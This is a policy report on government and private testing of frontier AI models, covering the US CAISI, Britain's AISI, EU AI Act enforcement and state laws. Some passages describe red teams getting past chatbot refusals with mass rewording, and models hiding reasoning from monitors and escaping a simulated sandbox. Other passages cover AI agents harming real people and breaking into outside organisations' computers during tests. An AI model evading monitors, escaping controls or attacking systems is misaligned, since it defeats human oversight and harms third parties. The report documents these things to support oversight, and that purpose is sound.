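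| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Are the questions public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | Yes |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | Yes |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | Yes |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | No |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | Only to a few outsiders |

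DeepSeek's model may have seen some public questions during training. That can't be the full explanation, because the model also did badly on the public hacking puzzles. DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests that suited its model.

To combine the scores, the centre treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

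p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Staff fit these values to all the results and then convert ability to a points scale. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The centre's job includes promoting American AI, which gives it a reason to find that Chinese models lag behind. It reduced the risk of bias by committing to its set of tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly.

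In July the centre assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, had published no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, or its resistance to attackers who try to take control of it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported results on all three. The model never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software.

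Staff didn't need permission to test Z.ai's model, because the company had published its weights, the numbers that make it work, and they could run it on rented servers. American companies keep their leading models on their own computers. To compare hacking ability fairly, the centre used versions of three American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which the companies don't offer to the public. The centre therefore relies more on companies' goodwill when it tests leading American models than when it tests foreign open ones.

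### The events of 2026

In April the White House asked the centre's new director, Collin Burns, to resign after four days in the job. Officials had realised that he used to be a researcher at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then.

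White House officials also restricted what the centre could publish. In May they had it take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing assessments while they put the executive order into effect. The centre did post its summary of the assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July (CAISI). In November it was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

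The June order gave the security agencies a larger role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd described this arrangement in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and asked them to let the centre keep working and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

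The centre and its test results seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision in June to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre's staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials would report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others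 told the news agency that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

### System cards

The centre publishes little, so the public learns about the risks of American frontier models largely from the companies that make them. A company usually publishes a system card with each major model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes these cards as technical reports on how a company developed, tested and deployed a system. Outside testers may contribute to this firm-supplied assessment, but the company chooses the tests, decides what counts as dangerous and selects what to publish.

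In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated the new models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, under a framework it wrote itself. It placed them below the top cybersecurity level, "Critical", because in its tests they could find software flaws and pieces of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack unaided. Such ratings determine what safeguards a model gets, so they are worth checking.

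CAISI has published no assessment of GPT-5.6. The nearest thing is a column of nine scores for the older GPT-5.5 in the appendix to the GLM-5.2 report. On one of the tests, which involved building attacks on browser software, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. The scores are useful for ranking models, but they don't show whether OpenAI drew the line between "High" and "Critical" in the right place.

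According to Transformer, OpenAI's card lists several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute discovered but none from the American centre, and the same is true of Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable. The American centre may have found vulnerabilities but reported them privately, or the government may have classified its results.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review and called the process "productive". In its safety summary, OpenAI described the model as significantly harder to trick into misbehaving than GPT-5.6. Readers have only the company's account, so they cannot tell whether the government's reviewers agreed.

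The administration wants companies to check themselves more thoroughly. At the end of September, AI companies signed an agreement with Trump to set up internal monitoring teams, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. They promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies will hire and pay the auditors, as Swiss banks do. But a Swiss bank must have an auditor, who must report to FINMA, whereas Trump called the AI agreement morally binding. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

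### Too little money or too little standing

The best evidence that money matters comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute has several times the centre's budget and, like the centre, can't compel companies to do anything, yet companies include its findings in their system cards. This suggests that a lack of legal power isn't the only reason the American centre has so little to show. However, Transformer also credits the institute's close ties to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money.

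Doubling the centre's budget would let it test more models, and more thoroughly, but it would still need a company's consent to examine a closed model and the White House's consent to publish. Lifting the halt on publication would cost very little, because staff are still doing the tests. Although money was short, the government gave part of the testing to the NSA and other agencies, which can do it in secret, instead of leaving it all to industry.

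Some of that secrecy can reasonably be defended, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But that risk doesn't explain why officials removed an announcement that only named three companies. That decision and the removal of Burns suggest that the centre's weak position in the government has limited it at least as much as its budget has.

The two problems also make each other worse. A researcher who might accept a lower salary to do important public work has less reason to join an office that can't publish its findings and whose director lost his job after four days. A larger budget would help with salaries, but it wouldn't let the office publish or make its director's job more secure.

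Obernolte's bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis, which might help it keep staff and make it harder for a later president to abolish. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the bill's $20 million, the centre could do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Companies could still ignore the results.

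## The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain gives a similar office much more money than CAISSI gets. Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and by AISI's own account it receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million. That is slightly more than the $84 million the Institute for Progress estimated CAISSI would need to do all its jobs. Like CAISSI, AISI has no regulatory powers, so its record helps show what a testing office can get with money and what it can get only with legal authority.

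### Six times the budget, or 48 times

The government's June 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The science department, which housed AISI before it joined the Cabinet Office, includes the sum in a research budget for the four years to March 2030 (DSIT, 2026). The £240 million averages £60 million a year over that period. In October 2026 the finance ministry announced another £120 million but didn't say what period it would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over the same four years, the extra money would raise the average to £90 million a year.

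Press comparisons of the institute's funding with that of CAISI, its American counterpart, vary widely because they use different figures. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compared a British total for several years with a single year of American funding. Mint, an Indian newspaper, compared one year of funding in each country, and Transformer also counted CAISI's temporary loan.

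| Comparison | British figure | American figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Star | £360 million in total ($480 million) | $10 million for one year | 48 to 1 |
| Mint | £66 million a year ($88 million) | $10 million a year | about 9 to 1 |
| Transformer | AISI's yearly funding | about $15 million for 2026, with the loan | almost 6 to 1 |

Transformer's ratio is the fairest for 2026, because it compares what each office could spend that year. If the loan ends and Congress does not replace it, the gap will return to about nine to one.

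AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The Star. That is almost exactly the top of the ordinary civil-service pay scale in Washington, so much higher pay does not explain how Britain recruited them. Some staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

Paying 100 people the maximum would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the yearly budget. The rest has to cover other staff, overheads, grants and testing. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it doesn't have to ask AI companies for computers to run its research.

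### From a test to a repair

By March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, some before release and some after. Its staff run many of the tests with Inspect, software they wrote and released for free. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States.

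One team tries to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping criminals. A New York Times reporter, whose article The Star republished, watched the team ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the team used a program to send it thousands of reworded requests until it answered. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. It gives such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

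AI models' safeguards have become harder to break. According to a government press release of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. But AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

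In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI credited AISI with finding vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that companies take AISI's findings seriously, because a company has little reason to publicise a weakness it doesn't think is real. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have delayed the model if it had been unable to fix the vulnerabilities.

Public testers can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. It stopped its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls and began watching tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An office that only read companies' reports would have avoided this risk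 but learned less.

### A simulated break-in

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test called Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps built a simulated network for a fictional research company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the defences. The designers left no deliberate way in. Each model started on a connected computer without a password for the company's network. It was given the goal of gaining control of the research division's Windows systems, and no further help.

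| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6's failure fits OpenAI's judgement that the model could not carry out a complete attack unaided, at least against a well-defended target. By May, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had completed a 32-step attack on another of AISI's simulated networks.

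AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The test therefore doesn't show that these models could break into a company with an alert security team. But AISI thought the models could do better with improved tools, more computing power or human guidance.

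The NCSC responded by telling British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Each attack run cost only a few hundred dollars, so AISI probably needed its large budget mainly for specialists who could design a realistic network and interpret what the models did.

### Models that are harder to monitor

AI companies often monitor a model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties this method depends on were weakening.

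The researchers had models answer maths problems without writing out any working, and measured each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor that reads a model's written working can miss reasoning the model does not write out.

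The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. In another test, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Recent models got past the monitor more often than older ones, but it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

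All of this happened in tests, some of which gave the models explicit instructions. AISI did not report how often models leave out their reasoning in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. Some of the evidence came from a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off, which an outsider with access only to the public product could not have tested.

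### Who tests first

AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so the company decides which version AISI tests, when and for how long. This arrangement worked well in April 2026, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's first Mythos model. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations.

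On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

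American officials wanted time to secure US systems before sharing the models with allies. That is a reasonable aim when a model is good at hacking, but a short head start would achieve it without keeping AISI out until after release. One official said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, it had not always shut AISI out, because the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned that test in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged in the letter that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, but said its "trusted relationships" still let it test a range of important models.

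Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the change on 12 October and credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

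AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, so the agreement had some practical effect. But AISI lost and regained access without any change in its technical skill, and a bigger budget would not have prevented the interruption. Ministers had to negotiate with a foreign government to restore access.

### Other ties to the companies

Taxpayers fund AISI's core work, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. Companies do support some related programmes. AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI behave as intended. According to AISI, the project had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026 and was funding 60 research projects. Amazon's cloud business offered the researchers up to £5 million in computing credits.

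OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a larger contribution, up to £200 million in credits for using their models, to the AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body that the government announced in October. The lab will also receive £100 million of public money. The credits give the government a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests, though they may be worth accepting because the lab needs good models to detect biological threats.

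AISI also recruits from these companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI and now advises the prime minister. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale removed a direct financial conflict, but friendships and the prospect of a future job remain. Recruiting only people with no connection to the industry would deprive AISI of much of the expertise that makes its tests useful. The White House was stricter when it removed Collin Burns from CAISI, and lost an experienced researcher.

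People also move from government to AI companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected to Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to a global lobbying role. Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information. Clifford did not work for AISI, but an AISI tester hoping for a job at an AI company would have a similar reason not to offend it.

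Outsiders can check only part of AISI's work. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star. The December monitoring report included a model code-named DERWENT without identifying its maker, so readers cannot compare that result with the company's own claims. It is easier to justify keeping working attack methods secret than withholding the name of the model's maker.

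AISI may not know how the models it tests were made. It describes its access to companies' development methods as "privileged", but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety work with AISI but withhold details of training.

Parliament has also found AISI hard to question. The business committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when the committee's members would be away. Its chair complained to de Zoete in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026).

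### A legal right to test

Ministers have so far declined to give AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked about them in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator can examine, but it works less well for a general model that can break into computers, because the danger exists before any industry uses the model.

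In June 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the government's promised AI bill. The government pointed out that AISI had been one of only a few organisations to test Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement. In her letter, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

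A law could require companies to submit a model for testing before offering it in Britain, and specify how long AISI would have to test it and whether it could switch off the safeguards. That would stop a company from refusing a test while selling to British customers. Such a law might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to choose between disobeying that order and staying out of the British market. If it stayed out, Britain would lose access to the product as well as the test.

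Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation would end AISI's reliance on goodwill, but they focus on how the institute can be useful when it can't get access to models. They suggest that it help private British testing firms become trusted providers, with Inspect as a common tool, and do more research on verifying AI developers' claims. This work would survive another dispute with Washington, but the testing firms, like AISI, would need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

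## Laws that rely on AI companies' own risk reports

Unlike AISI, the European Union has a legal right to test advanced AI models. Since 2 August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. But the law first requires the company to assess its own model and report the result, and officials might never test it themselves. California and New York have also passed laws that rely on companies' own reports.

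### What a company must report in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not signed it but must still obey the Act.

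The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the work in steps:

1. The company writes a framework explaining how it will measure risks and what level of risk it will accept. It sends this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. Before releasing a model, the company works out how it could cause harm. Every company must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation.
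3. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the results with its own limits, leaving a safety margin.
4. It sends the AI Office a Model Report containing the test results and its reasons for going ahead.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company sends a shorter version first. A company therefore doesn't need the office's approval to release a model, and the public may be using it before any official has read the report.

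AI companies have more freedom under these laws than banks that use internal models. A bank's estimates go into a formula set by the regulator, whereas an AI company both estimates the risk and decides how much of it is acceptable. The company can also express its estimate in words such as "moderate", which are hard to compare with another company's.

Companies must also report serious incidents. They have two days if their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

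### Evaluators chosen by the company

The code also requires an independent outside evaluator to test the model. The company chooses the evaluator and explains its choice in the Model Report. The code sets no fee, but the company must give the evaluator enough access, time, computing power and other resources. In the terms used for banks and insurers, the evaluator is a firm-paid assessor.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be acceptable. It can also go ahead without an evaluator if it looked early and found nobody qualified, for instance after advertising for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company that dislikes scrutiny could advertise on terms few evaluators would accept.

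After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators may be freer to criticise than one working for the company before a launch, although the company still writes the criteria for choosing them.

### The AI Office's staff and outside experts

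Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that those two teams alone needed at least 200 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) instead described the expansion as already under way.

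In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, but AISI can pay more. The office also hires only EU citizens, and its recruitment takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs. Transformer cites a think tank's estimate that the office had €46.5 million in funding, less than half the £100 million with which AISI began. More money would help, but the Commission would also have to change its pay scales and hiring rules.

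The office buys some of the expertise it lacks from consultants whom the Commission chooses and pays. It offered contracts worth €9.08 million for technical help with assessing risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the contract on CBRN weapons and will supply threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). One member, SecureBio, had earlier won a contract from CAISSI for similar tests (SecureBio, 2026).

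SaferAI is also a member of the group. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, has urged the AI Office to use its new powers early and concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for a small staff, though SaferAI could gain work if the office did more testing.

The Commission has also recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests. They can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which gives the office a reason to run its own evaluation.

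By a rough calculation, the office's 38 current safety staff could test eight or nine models a year if they spent a quarter of their time on it. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. If three people spent 20 days on each of the four compulsory risks, testing one model would take 240 working days, a little over a year of one person's time. The real number of models would probably be lower, because a biologist can't replace a hacking specialist. Still, the office seems to have enough people to test some of the most important models, though not every new version.

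### The power to test, and its first use

The Act's *Article 92*, as published on the European Commission's website, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the company's information is not enough to judge whether the company obeys the law, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Testing by officials is therefore a backup to the company's report, even if the office has staff to spare.

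Once the office decides to test, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand source code, model weights and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the officials try. The Commission can appoint experts from a standing list, after considering any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but doesn't choose one.

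The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and in urgent cases it can do so before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

So far the Commission has mainly asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some companies had to explain their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and more than 30 others had to account for missing summaries of their training data.

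In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

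Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. By then it had not fined either company or announced an evaluation of its own.

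The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because they happened during testing. Some lawyers think the rules apply only to models already on the market. A Commission official gave a broader reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If these lawyers are right, a company could follow the reporting rules while an unreleased model was doing damage.

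### Checking a report without the model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is an example of a published company risk report, though it is not the confidential Model Report that the EU's code requires. An official could check some of its claims at a desk, but not the most important one.

| Claim | What an official can check on paper | What further evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model's cybersecurity risk is "High" under OpenAI's framework | Whether the reported results fit the framework's definition of "High" | None, if the results are correct |
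| The model can find software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack unaided | Which tests OpenAI describes, and whether they were hard enough to justify the claim | New attack tests on a version without safeguards |
| Britain's AISI found vulnerabilities | Only that OpenAI credits AISI | AISI's confirmation and records |
| No worse result is missing (implied) | Almost nothing | Test logs and interviews with staff |

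The second claim kept the model below OpenAI's top risk level, "Critical". A model might fail to complete an attack because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. An official reading the card can look for those flaws in the testing but can't tell how the model would have done in a better test. AISI's simulated break-in gave some independent evidence, but AISI needed access to the model to run it.

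A Model Report should give officials more information, including at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a software fault spoiled a share q of the attempts and made the model look less capable, the chance that n random samples include at least one spoiled attempt is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Share of attempts spoiled | Chance of seeing one in 5 samples | Chance of seeing one in 100 samples |
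|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99% |

Five samples would probably expose a fault that ruined half the test but could easily miss one that ruined a tenth. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should routinely do so for the most important tests. It could also ask for a numbered list of all attempts and choose the samples itself, which would prevent the company from redrawing until it got a flattering set. Neither step requires access to the model or much money.

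More samples won't reveal that the company chose the wrong tests. CAISI had to run its own tests before it could question DeepSeek's results. Some claims can only be checked with internal company data. The evaluator METR needed such data to conclude that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating.

Officials can learn from a company's employees about bad results that the company left out of its report, and this could be the cheapest way to discover them. AP reports that the Commission can interview staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

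### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This requirement covers some of the period before release that is in dispute in Europe.

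New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models (2026)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither state requires a developer to hire an outside assessor.

| | European Union | California | New York |
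|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Model Report, sent to the AI Office | Published framework and report on each new model | Published framework and report on each new model |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Time allowed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
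| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. According to Government Technology, the office will assess large developers and publish a report each year. It can also make rules and enforce some of the law's duties, while the state's attorney general enforces others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

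The department has long experience of supervising companies through their own filings. New York created it in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments. The former insurance department had proposed the NAIC's filing exemption for rated bonds. The department's examiners should know how a firm can make its risks look smaller, but the department will need to hire people who can test AI models.

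New York's office could use its rule-making power to ask developers for evidence behind their public reports, such as test records. California's emergency office has less power. It can compare the reports it receives and ask questions, but SB 53 doesn't let it examine a model. An official there could notice that two companies describe similar incidents differently without being able to tell which account is right.

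SB 53 doesn't charge developers for oversight, so the emergency office has to rely on its ordinary budget. New York's department pays for much of its work by charging the banks and insurers it regulates. If it also charges AI developers, the new office could grow without competing for general tax money.

The federal government could weaken both laws. Government Technology reports that an executive order sought to limit states' power to regulate AI and put federal broadband funding at risk for states that didn't comply. This could make states hesitate to hire specialists for an office that might lose its powers.

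### The case for company reports, and its limits

Company reports are a sensible place to start because developers already test their models before release. They also know how they trained a model and which results surprised them, which an official starting from scratch would need months to learn. If the AI Office had to test every model before release, its small staff could delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

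A legal duty also makes a report more trustworthy than a voluntary system card. The EU can fine a company that answers a formal request with false or misleading information. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith.

But the penalty may be too small to deter a false report. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so the largest EU fine is €600 million. If an honest report would delay a model and cost the company €200 million, the fine deters a false one only if the chance of detection is at least one in three. A $1 million penalty in California wouldn't outweigh that gain even if the state always discovered the lie. Bad publicity might outweigh it, but only if someone discovers the lie.

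It is harder still to punish a company for a weak test that it describes honestly. A developer can give its model an easy set of tasks, report the results accurately and conclude that the risk is acceptable under limits it wrote itself. The EU's code requires state-of-the-art methods to prevent this, but officials need considerable expertise to argue that a company's methods fall short. German bank supervisors approved banks' models in advance and still received estimates that were too low.

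A bigger budget wouldn't remove the need for company reports, but it would make them riskier to falsify. If companies released 25 of these models a year, the AI Office would have to test eight or nine, chosen at random, to have the example's one-in-three chance of catching a false report. That assumes its tests always expose false reports. If they exposed only half of them, it would have to test about 17 models.

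## Proposals to license or fund private assessors of AI

A government that can't hire enough people to test AI models could instead supervise private assessors who do the testing. Several American proposals take this approach. They differ mainly in whether an AI company may choose its assessor and in how the assessor gets its money.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a new kind of business, the licensed private regulator. The government would decide what result it wanted, such as few accidents involving self-driving cars, and license firms that showed they could achieve it. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. Each firm could set rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations, and the government would audit the firms.

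Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, first published the idea of regulatory markets in 2019. They think legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry standards bodies have the technical knowledge, but relying on them lets companies decide how much risk the public should bear in exchange for faster innovation. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make that choice, and competition would push private regulators to develop better methods. For example, a private regulator of banks could build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions, the kind of tool Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to produce. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has also argued for a market in AI testing companies.

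Private regulators would compete for clients, much as rating agencies do, and Clark's employer would be one of the clients. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's licensing rules and its checks on results to keep private regulators honest. This could work well for a common problem such as fraudulent payments, because a lax regulator's clients would soon have noticeably more fraud, but it would work less well for rare disasters.

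Suppose a private regulator oversees ten AI models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident that year if the regulator is competent and a 3% chance if it is lax. The chance of five years without an incident is 61% under the competent regulator (0.99^50) and 22% under the lax one (0.97^50). Because a clean record would be less than three times as likely under the competent regulator, the government would have to judge private regulators' methods as well as their results. It would therefore still need many of the technical experts it has trouble hiring.

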